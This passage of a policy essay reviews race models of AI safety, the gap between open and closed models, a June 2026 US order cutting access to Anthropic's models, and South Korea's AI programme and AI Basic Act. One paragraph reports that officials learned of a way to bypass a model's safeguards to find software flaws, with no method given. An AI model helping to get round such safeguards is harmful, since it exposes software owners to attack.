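Real laggards are not always discouraged. Doraszelski (2003) gives the example of Celera Genomics, which in 1998 challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project to be the first to sequence the human genome. Celera looked hopelessly late, but its challenge led the project to move its target date from 2005 to 2003 and work much faster in 1999. Celera still finished a draft first, in 2000.

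These patent models leave out accidents. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds them to a race between two states. Each state can deploy a risky technology early or wait until it knows how to make it safer. If the laggard has little capability, or the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety for a chance at the lead, and the danger to both states falls if it catches up. Making a technology safer can also backfire, because states become more willing to deploy it.

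In both this model and the worked example, risk is highest in a middle range, and a laggard that is far behind behaves like a country with too little time. Where a middle power falls depends on how far behind it is and how hostile it is to the leaders. Britain and South Korea are allies of the United States, so an American lead should worry them less than it worries China, which by Stafford and colleagues' reasoning gives them less reason to gamble.

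*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. In the experiment, paired volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps, but unsafe choices added to the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

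The planned tests did not support the study's hypotheses. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option as often as those who faced 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In unplanned analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and less likely if they were ahead.

The effect of being ahead is weak. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The response to the opponent's last move was much more robust. The players had no deadline, since the game could end at random after any round from the fifth onwards. The experiment gives more support to the idea that players rush when their opponents do than to the idea that players who are behind act recklessly.

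### Short races and long races

Deadlines for catching up often rest on a second belief that the race will soon be over. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models how the length of a race affects safety. Competitors earn a small gain at each of a fixed number of development steps, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. Developers who ignore safety move faster and spend less, but they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. Competitors tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

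In the model's examples, the prize is worth 10,000 and each step earns 4. If the race has 100 steps, the prize comes to 100 a step, so speed matters far more than the income from each step. If it has a million steps, the prize comes to 0.01 a step, and developers do better by protecting that income. Unsafe development mostly spreads in short races unless setbacks are very likely, while safe development usually spreads in long ones.

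In a short race where unsafe developers work one and a half times as fast, Han and colleagues find that the outcome depends on the probability of a setback:

- **Below 33%,** unsafe development spreads, and the developers as a group are better off for it.
- **Between 33% and 78%,** unsafe development still spreads, although all of them would do better if everyone were careful.
- **Above 78%,** careful development spreads without any rules.

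Regulation therefore helps only in the second case, and below 33% it would hold back worthwhile risks. Han and colleagues find the same pattern when the developers share the setbacks, but they measure welfare by the developers' own payoffs. Harm to people outside the race could justify regulation at much lower probabilities.

A minister who calls the next three years decisive is claiming that the race is short. If the race is actually long, the regular income from selling and using AI matters more than finishing first, and a country that skips safety work puts that income at risk. A false belief about the length of the race can therefore do the same damage as a false belief about the window of opportunity.

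### Whether a shared catastrophe restrains racers

Several models from 2025 and 2026 include a possible disaster that would hit every competitor, whoever caused it. Their results differ on whether this prospect slows a race.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a greater shared catastrophe does not make competitors wait. In the model, two equal players compete for a single prize, and the loser gets almost nothing. Each compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first. The catastrophe would harm a player equally in both cases, so it cancels out and only the prize affects the choice. A greater catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which the players deploy even though they expect a net loss. Tan finds that making the player who deploys liable for the damage, or sharing the prize, can remove this range.

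Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms earn profits throughout the race, can watch each other and can change speed at any time. The danger begins when the more advanced firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate as safety research and institutions improve. The firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

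The models' predictions differ mostly because of what the players have to lose and whether they can respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster would end the firms' profits, and each firm can respond to the other's restraint by holding back too. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep going. His model fits a government that thinks the leaders will build dangerous AI whatever it does. But a middle power that believes this has no reason to join the race unless it also believes it can win the prize itself.

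In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even when the firms practise restraint, the latecomer races at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may pause to let safety research or its rival catch up. The latecomer's speed adds no danger until it reaches the frontier, because the risk depends only on the most advanced firm. From then on, it has to slow down too. Restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide what they have built, since a firm can then gain a larger lead before its rival responds.

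*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates the effect of competition with three racing laboratories. They take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they would take 69 months, and the probability would fall to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a published scenario, so the results depend on that scenario and are not forecasts.

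Gan's results matter to countries thinking of joining the race because each laboratory races harder when there are more of them. One laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep if they coordinated. Governments that favour open-weight models cannot expect the full benefit of openness, because developers usually release such models late and keep some of their research private.

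*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed, but that a cautious public entrant can improve the outcome in some circumstances. A national laboratory in a middle power might therefore help if it had no deadline, but one founded to catch up before a window closes is unlikely to be cautious.

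### Acting early for fear of decline

Security scholars have long discussed a related idea, often called "better now than later". A state that expects to weaken may prefer to fight today, even with poor odds, because it expects worse odds later. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, analysts since the ancient Greek historian Thucydides have seen uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power as a cause of war. They add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states act too quickly in a crisis.

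The argument applies to AI even if the window has no fixed closing date. If a government thinks its position gets worse every year, it sees each year of safety testing as a delay that weakens it further, and it may accept a gamble it would otherwise refuse. But the analogy with war is loose, because a state that attacks can stop its rival's rise, whereas a middle power that hurries its AI programme does nothing to slow the United States or China.

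The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow doubted in 1984 that states act on windows of opportunity in this way. Some behaviour in earlier technology races also suggests that governments may talk about a deadline more readily than they act on it. Britain accepted a slower 5G rollout in order to remove Huawei equipment, and DARPA's director invoked a Japanese threat that he did not believe in.

### When there is more than one prize

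Most of these models have one prize, and a competitor that misses it gets little or nothing. Middle powers may want something less than the lead, such as reliable access to good models or a share of the market. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) measures sovereignty by the share of a country's AI capability that comes from its own sources. A country can also build its power with foreign models and data centres. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to halt work on superintelligence, includes the size of the winner's advantage as a variable. If that advantage is small, losing a safe race does a country little harm.

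Konrad notes that the discouragement effect on laggards weakens when players can also win smaller prizes for single battles. A country that expects to profit from a good translation model or a successful chip design may therefore keep investing even when it has no chance of taking the lead.

In the worked example, this means giving late arrival some value. If that value is more than 25, a country whose window is shorter than two years enters carefully instead of staying out, since it would be late even if it hurried. If the window lasts between two and three years, the country keeps cutting safety unless late arrival is worth more than 87. Late arrival kept much more of its value in steel than in memory chips.

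Latecomers can also gain by waiting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. This resembles Gerschenkron's point that a latecomer can borrow what others have paid to develop. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When leading is very valuable, the bargain holds only for some sizes of the gap between the two.

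Access to foreign AI may do more than any of this to reduce the pressure to rush. If a country in the example could buy access worth more than 62 after costs, it would never choose hasty work. With three years available, it would still develop its own system carefully unless the access was worth more than 75. These results assume the country can trust the supplier. If access is worth 80 but there is a one-in-four chance that the supplier will withdraw it and leave the country with nothing, the expected value of access falls to 60. A country with between two and three years left would then do better to skip the safety work.

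## Is there a catch-up window in AI?

How long a window in AI stays open, and how much a country loses by missing it, depend on whether the country wants to build frontier models, use AI widely in its economy and public services, or supply something the leading developers cannot easily get elsewhere. The four tests give different results for these aims.

### How far behind the followers are

The strongest evidence that the frontier is still within reach comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, unlike those of closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open release by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The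 best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures mostly give longer gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compares models on cybersecurity alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of task that models can complete half the time, using data from the evaluation organisation METR. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from those with secret ones.

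| Source | What it compares | Gap between open and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Combined index of tests | 3 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Developers can train on public test questions, on purpose or by accident, so the scores probably overstate the followers' abilities. Raschka adds that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

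The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it fell another 29 days behind in the next month because no better open model came out. A single figure taken between releases can therefore make the gap look as if it is on a widening trend. Over a longer period it has changed little. Epoch AI calculated an average gap of three months for models released up to about October 2025, and by September 2026 its average was about four months.

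These figures are good news for countries that want to use AI, but less so for those that want to build it. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese companies and Amazon. South Korea's models are in some respects the strongest effort by a middle power, but they still trail the best from both leading countries. There is evidence that a follower with a very large home economy can stay only a few months behind, but not that a smaller country can.

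### What it takes to build a frontier model

The change most likely to have opened a window for developers came in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, in January 2025. *Kimi K3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, credits DeepSeek with moving to the new method faster than many American companies.

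If new methods give latecomers an opening, the gap should have been unusually small when those methods appeared. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around the release of R1. But by Raschka's count, R1 was 130 days behind at launch, compared with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. R1 is the best candidate for a window, and the two sources disagree about it, so it is hard to claim that one opened.

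Reasoning models also did not make the leaders' experience obsolete, as the oxygen furnace did to the skills of open-hearth steel crews. The models still needed chips, data and experienced researchers, and the leaders had the most of all three. Interconnects attributes the success of Kimi K3, Moonshot's model before K3.1, to work on data, algorithms and training environments, the same things American companies were improving. This is catch-up along the leaders' path, as in memory chips, rather than leapfrogging.

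A comparison of countries with similar starting points is hard to find. France's Mistral AI is the obvious counterpart to DeepSeek and Moonshot, but its home market is much smaller. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes Mistral as expanding into hosting other developers' models and relying more on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's money and customers. Mistral still develops models, and its difficulties could come from size, timing or both.

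There is better evidence that entry is becoming harder. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving roughly 18% for everyone else. New capacity doubles every nine months, so if a government buys the same amount of computing power every year, its share of new capacity halves every nine months.

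Spending shows the same imbalance. Brookings cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States was nearly $286 billion in 2025, and expects five American companies to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. POSCO's founders needed one large loan and a patient government, but a country trying to keep up with these companies would need to raise such large sums repeatedly.

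Following is cheaper than leading because the follower knows what works. According to Interconnects, Moonshot competes with Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources. One inexpensive method is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. But distillation leaves the follower dependent on the leader, who can try to block it.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raises other doubts in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*. He argues that following the leaders tends to be easiest soon after a new method appears, and that newer systems need a great deal of computing power to run as well as to train. A country could download an excellent model and still lack the data centres to use it.

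Countries can still develop some AI despite the cost. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Such a model may serve local languages and researchers well. But judged by how much harder entry has become, the window for any single middle power to reach the frontier is closing, if it was ever open.

### If AI speeds up AI research

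A lead that has stayed at a few months could still become decisive if AI systems speed up research itself. The developer with the best model would use it to build the next one sooner, creating a feedback loop. Forethought, a research organisation, considers a future in which the United States produces, for example, 99% of world output and middle powers fall behind by default.

In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a follower 4.4 months behind faces a leader that can complete tasks roughly 1.7 times as long (2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>). If the doubling time halved and the follower stayed 4.4 months behind, the ratio would rise to about three, and the follower's model would be a much weaker substitute for the leader's.

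It is less certain whether that is happening to followers. In the same data, the tasks that open models could handle were doubling faster, every 3.9 months, so open models were gaining on closed ones. One strong release can change such a trend, and open models also get some of the speed-up because their developers use AI too. The argument for a final deadline depends on the leaders keeping their best research tools to themselves, and in 2026 a government showed how abruptly access could end.

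### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the model's more restricted public version. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

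Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had seen the method used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and thought other public models could find them too.

The order took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Later that month the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, the German broadcaster DW reported. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to several security conditions, and customers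 regained access to Fable 5 the next day. The government also pressed OpenAI to limit access to its new GPT-5.6, but later dropped that restriction.

The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and customers could use slightly older models in the meantime. It is strong evidence that the United States can cut off its allies within hours, but only weak evidence that it intends to, because the order was aimed at a security flaw and affected American users just as much. As the example in the previous section showed, even a moderate chance of losing a supplier can make a hasty national project look worthwhile.

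The cut-off gave middle powers a stronger motive to build frontier models but did not make them any easier or cheaper to build. A longer cut-off would raise the cost, since developers abroad could no longer study or distil the restricted models.

The size of the gap also affects how likely cut-offs are. Leicht's *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that restricting a model achieves little if others can soon copy it, while a lasting lead makes restriction more valuable. If he is right, governments will be most tempted to withhold models when the alternatives are worst, which is when losing access would hurt foreign customers most.

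### Carnegie's four scenarios

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) builds four scenarios based on how fast the frontier advances and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best AI systems and cheap or open alternatives.

Fast progress and a large premium lead to a scenario called Chokepoint World. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, learns to prevent distillation and protects its research. The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls, and the gap between American and Chinese systems grows. The US government then has the means and the motive to ration access to the best models. A middle power's best protection may be a place in the supply chain, or some other tie, that makes the United States reluctant to cut it off.

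Their names for the other three scenarios are Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, and Tiered Access. The two variables also suggest what a country should do in each remaining combination:

- **Slow progress, small premium.** Good models are cheap and easy to replace, so a country gains by putting them to better use than its competitors do.
- **Fast progress, small premium.** Models are still easy to get, but companies and ministries have little time to reorganise around them. Retraining and quick changes to old procedures matter more than owning a model.
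- **Slow progress, large premium.** The owners of the best systems can sell access on their own terms for years. A country should bargain for reliable access and keep enough computing power to run a fallback.

Countries can combine these strategies, and Winter-Levy and his colleagues expect the world to move between scenarios. Their two variables are linked, because building ever larger models may both speed up progress and favour whoever has the most computing power. They recommend measures that work in several futures, above all control of a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain that others cannot do without.

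Late 2026 fits none of the four neatly. Progress is fast, but the premium varies with the task. Mozilla finds that either an open or a closed model will do for tasks of under eight hours, and that one open model came within two points of Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of its price. In cybersecurity, a six-month lag could leave a country facing attackers with better tools. A country's finance ministry and its cyber defence agency could therefore sensibly want different strategies.

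### Using AI well

The opportunity to adopt AI widely has no obvious closing date. Models keep getting cheaper, and a hospital that starts using them in 2029 can choose from better ones than a hospital that started in 2026, and can learn from the earlier hospital's mistakes. Adoption therefore seems to get easier with time, unlike entry into the memory chip industry, which became harder. No single change opened the opportunity, and a late adopter does not need to displace anyone.

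Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Späth (2026) goes further in *The Great AI Game*, published by the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip). He thinks the first to arrive can win the contest between the United States and China, but that all other states are in a different position. They can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building frontier models, because open models keep catching up within months. In his view, most governments are preparing for a race they cannot win when they should be choosing and managing their dependence on others.

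Späth cautions that open models are the equaliser only for now. Companies are working to protect their best systems from imitation. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it. If the US did ban them, or if China stopped publishing its models, a country that had planned on free alternatives might find that the newest one was a year old.

Waiting is also risky. Leicht compares a country that benefits from cheap AI but finds no lasting role in the AI economy to the weavers who did well out of machine-made yarn until the power loom arrived. Brookings warns that Europe could spend years arguing over where to put its projects while American and Chinese platforms become too deeply embedded to remove. Smartphone operating systems are a precedent for this kind of lock-in, but latecomers missed only the chance to own a platform and could still sell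 and use phones.

Brookings sees the remaining opening in physical and industrial AI, which controls robots, factories and infrastructure. American companies are less dominant there than in general-purpose models. But China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about two million in operation, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan. Brookings therefore advises middle powers to avoid competing on price and focus on power grids, hospitals, railways and other places where buyers care who controls the system.

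That advice is sensible, but the evidence for a window is thin. Brookings says that the window remains open and that long development times make delay especially dangerous, but it names no event that opened the window and no date or threshold at which it will close. Long development times are a good reason to start early on anything worth doing, but they don't show that a country starting in 2030 will be too late to enter the market.

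### Holding a chokepoint

Some middle powers already control supplies that AI developers need. Brookings lists several from Europe, Japan and South Korea, including lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) gives four routes to more control over AI, one of which is to specialise in one part of the supply chain.

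Leicht's roadmap emphasizes this approach most. He advises middle powers to look for a bottleneck, something that becomes scarcer and more valuable as intelligence becomes cheap, rather than enter a race they cannot win. They should buy only enough computing power to run essential systems at home. His examples of bottlenecks include chip supply, industrial data, robotics and ordinary manufacturing capacity. He reasons that if AI makes every factory more productive, an ally with many factories is worth more to the United States and can ask for access to models in return.

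Leicht anticipates the objection that AI will also strengthen American and Chinese industry until no niche is left for other countries. He replies that countries have long specialised according to comparative advantage, and that two powers absorbed in an AI race may not outproduce their allies in everything else. German or Japanese factories will therefore probably keep a role, but this does not guarantee them leverage, because useful suppliers can still be easy to replace.

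By these tests, chokepoints are a window mainly for countries that entered those industries long ago. The surge in demand for AI chips is a real change, and it made some incumbents' knowledge more valuable. South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory because its firms had decades of practice with ordinary memory. Winter-Levy and colleagues cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a bet that succeeded, and warn that countries which wait for certainty may be too late. But Taiwan is an example chosen after it had succeeded, and a government that wants to control the next chokepoint has to guess what will be scarce in twenty years.

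The United States also has leverage over foreign suppliers. Its export rules cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, so a supplier may not be free to withhold or sell it as it likes. Brookings advises middle powers against using their supply positions to apply pressure, since this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. Leicht wants middle powers to bring these positions to the bargaining table early, arguing that terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. This is also a closing-window narrative, but about negotiations rather than technology.

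Leicht seems to have changed his position since he wrote the roadmap. According to Reed, who introduces a podcast interview with him, he now thinks allied democracies should jointly build frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. He argues that once frontier AI becomes a core input to the economy, the countries that own it will keep pulling ahead. His disagreement with Späth is about whether an AI system that is a few months old will still be good enough. They could accept the same measurements of today's gap and still disagree about how much a gap of that length will matter in 2030.

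People in the United States also talk about a closing window. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that American leadership gives the country only a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads. If Americans expect other countries to find alternatives while those countries expect to be locked out, at least one side is wrong about the timing.

### Does rapid replacement help or exhaust latecomers?

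AI models have the short cycle that Lee recommends to latecomers. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, Fable 5.1 followed at the start of September, and Fable 5.2 had replaced it by mid-November. A newcomer does not need to master the models of 2023, and each release offers another chance to compete.

Memory chips also had a short cycle, and latecomers' chances depended on whether the leaders' advantages carried over from one generation to the next. In AI, many of them do. A data centre can train several successive models, and the revenue, researchers and experience behind one model help with its successor. A latecomer has to match these assets, which outlast any single model.

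Fast replacement also shortens the time a follower has to earn back its costs. Unlike a steelworks with an older process, an AI developer that matches last quarter's best models competes with a better product from the leader and with free models of similar quality. Samsung's other businesses covered its memory division's early losses, but few governments commit to funding an unprofitable product for a dozen generations.

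Timing a state programme is difficult for the same reason. If a government took two years to match today's best closed model, the leading models would by then handle tasks about 20 times as long, at Mozilla's rate of one doubling every 5.5 months. Japanese chipmakers handled this problem by working on two generations at once. The equivalent here would be to aim for the frontier two years ahead, which nobody can describe with much confidence.

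Users of AI are in a much better position than builders. When a new model replaces an old one, users who can switch get a better or cheaper model without having paid to build the last one. A government whose contracts let hospitals and tax offices change models keeps that benefit, and has an alternative if another Friday order arrives.

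## South Korea: the "last golden time" and the AI Basic Act

South Korea has more reason than most countries to think a latecomer can catch up, since POSCO and Samsung both overtook Japanese leaders. Neither company worked to an official deadline, but in AI the government is both running the effort and setting the deadline.

President Lee Jae-myung's government took office in 2025 promising to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. That November he told parliament in his budget speech that in the age of AI, a day's delay means falling a generation behind, as 윤 (2026) recalls in *[이재명 정부 1년]③'AI 3대 강국' 가시권 진입 성과...지속 가능한 생태계 구축은 과제*. On 18 November 2026, Eom Yeol of the science ministry spoke of the "last golden time". Ten days later, at the groundbreaking of a huge data centre on the east coast, Lee called the AI race "a silent war at the national level" (IANS's *Lee vows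 all-out efforts to lead global AI race*, 2026).

Lee's first warning and Eom's contradict each other if taken literally, because a country that lost a generation with every day of delay would have no golden time left after a year. They make more sense as arguments for spending. Lee was presenting a budget, and Eom was telling AI companies that the state and private investors both needed to spend more. Both men may have been sincere, but their warnings served the same purpose as DARPA's earlier warnings about Japan.

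To show the size of the gap, Eom cited scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gave the best American model 63, the best Chinese model 60 and the best Korean model 47. Korea also came third in a Stanford count of notable models, with 8 against 59 for the United States and 35 for China. 안 reports that in October about 91% of Koreans who used an AI app used ChatGPT. These figures show that Korea is behind two countries and ahead of the rest, but not that 2028 will be too late. Eom came closest to giving a reason when he said that the United States and China hold most of the computing power for the best models.

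### An elimination contest

In 2025 the science ministry started a contest to develop a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses. Teams receive state-funded chips, and the ministry drops the weaker teams after each round. The original aim was to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

Four teams competed for three places in the second round, which ended in August 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, a panel of outside experts for 35 and users for 25. The table shows each team's score on the Artificial Analysis index (서, 2026, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*) and the parts of the assessment it won (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*).

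| Team | Index score | Parts of the assessment it won | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | 47 | Artificial Analysis benchmark | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | None | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | Korean benchmark, specialist users | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | Expert panel, general public | Advanced |

Motif had joined the contest last and led the index by ten points. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, explained that its model had done worse than the others on usability (정, 2026, *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*). First and last place were only 4.0 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 in the expert evaluation and 5.0 in the user evaluation (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*).

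The 47 that Eom cited for Korea in November equals Motif's score in August. If both figures refer to the same model, Korea's place behind China depends on a developer that the state had dropped from its own contest three months earlier. The best model still in the contest had scored 37. The index is not designed to be read as a percentage, but 47 is only about 75% of the American score, far short of the original target.

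### The frontier project

The government responded with a larger project. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the state will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in return for shares, possibly in a company set up for the purpose. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data. Participating companies must match the state's money. Ryu said that competition had changed completely since Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, and that the contest's participants had told the ministry they could not compete at the frontier without a project on this scale.

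The contest continues alongside the frontier project. Under the original plan, each of the two finalists was to get 1,000 chips throughout 2027. They can now choose between joining the frontier project and adapting their models to particular industries. Early in October officials expected to pick the finalists by the end of 2026, but within a week the date had moved to February 2027, with the frontier project due to start in March, according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubted that anyone would use the contest's models once a better Korean one existed. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wanted the government to state its goal first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

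The stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models. This is a strange target for a country in a hurry, because anyone can already download those models, so matching them would add little to what Korean companies can do. The benefit would be a model that no foreign government could withdraw or stop updating, which would be worth having in 2030 as well as in 2028.

The AI budget has grown faster than the project list. It rose from 3.3 trillion won to 10.1 trillion in 2026, and for 2027 Lee has asked parliament for 21.3 trillion for AI and three "megaprojects" in semiconductors, data centres and physical AI. Urgency explains only part of this growth. The AI boom has raised Korean chipmakers' profits and taxes so much that the government expects its deficit to fall from 3.9% of national income to 0.1%, even though it plans a record increase in total spending (AsiaOne's *South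 Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment*, 2026). With that much new revenue, the government would probably have spent more on AI even without a deadline.

### The response to the American cut-off

The June 2026 cut-off gave Korean officials a more concrete reason to hurry. On 16 July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced that Korea would develop its own cybersecurity model by the end of the year (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*). Developers would train existing Korean models on security data, which is far cheaper than building a frontier model.

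Korea also moved closer to the American companies. On 17 June, five days after the American order, its AI safety institute signed an agreement with OpenAI on testing for high-risk uses. The science ministry signed one with Anthropic the next day. Officials had presumably been negotiating both agreements before the cut-off, and they went ahead despite it.

The cut-off seems to have strengthened the case for the frontier project more than created it. Ryu traced the change in thinking to April, two months before the order, and to what Mythos could do. Bae later gave two reasons for the project, cyber threats and the scientific and social problems that nobody had been able to solve.

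### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea also has one of the world's first comprehensive AI laws. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, before Lee took office, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. The act both promotes and regulates the industry.

Most of the Act's duties depend on what a system does. The law calls a system "high-impact" if it could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, for example in medicine, energy, transport, hiring or lending. Its provider must have a risk management plan and ensure human oversight. Companies must work out before launch whether their product is high-impact, and can ask the ministry if they are unsure. Providers of generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output, with clearer labels for realistic fake sound, images and video. There are exceptions where the use of AI is obvious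 or purely internal, according to 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a lawyer's guide for companies.

A separate set of duties covers the most powerful systems. According to 윤 (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, a system must meet three conditions:

- its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in total;
- it uses the most advanced technology;
- it could pose a grave risk to basic rights.

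The developer must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout, and monitor the system continuously.

The duties apply only to models that meet all three conditions, so they are narrower than the computing threshold alone suggests. A Korean model that trails the leaders could arguably be exempt because it doesn't use the most advanced technology, however much computing went into it. The contest's models probably fall below the threshold anyway, but the frontier project's model may reach it. If 10,000 chips ran for 90 days, each would need to sustain about 1.3 quadrillion operations a second to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is modest for chips of that generation. A contest finalist with 1,000 chips would need 900 days at the same rate.

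The Act does not apply to defence and national security. In November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates policy across ministries, decided to look first at a separate law for those areas (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The gap could matter for the state's own projects because the ministry says the frontier project will serve national security, and the planned cybersecurity model may also have military users.

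For the Act's first year, the government has also given companies a grace period on fines and focused on guidance. 심 (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that Amazon's cloud business has praised this approach as an example for other countries.

### Amendments in both directions

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of parliament introduced nine bills to amend the Act. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes most of them. The strictest, from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, without relying on a computing threshold alone. A bill from the governing Democratic Party would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may do. Others would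 require security reviews before public bodies use AI, and extend the high-impact group to systems that assign or manage workers.

Three bills were friendlier to industry. One would confirm that developers may train on non-personal data. Another would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling, and a third would divide labelling duties between model developers and the companies that use their models.

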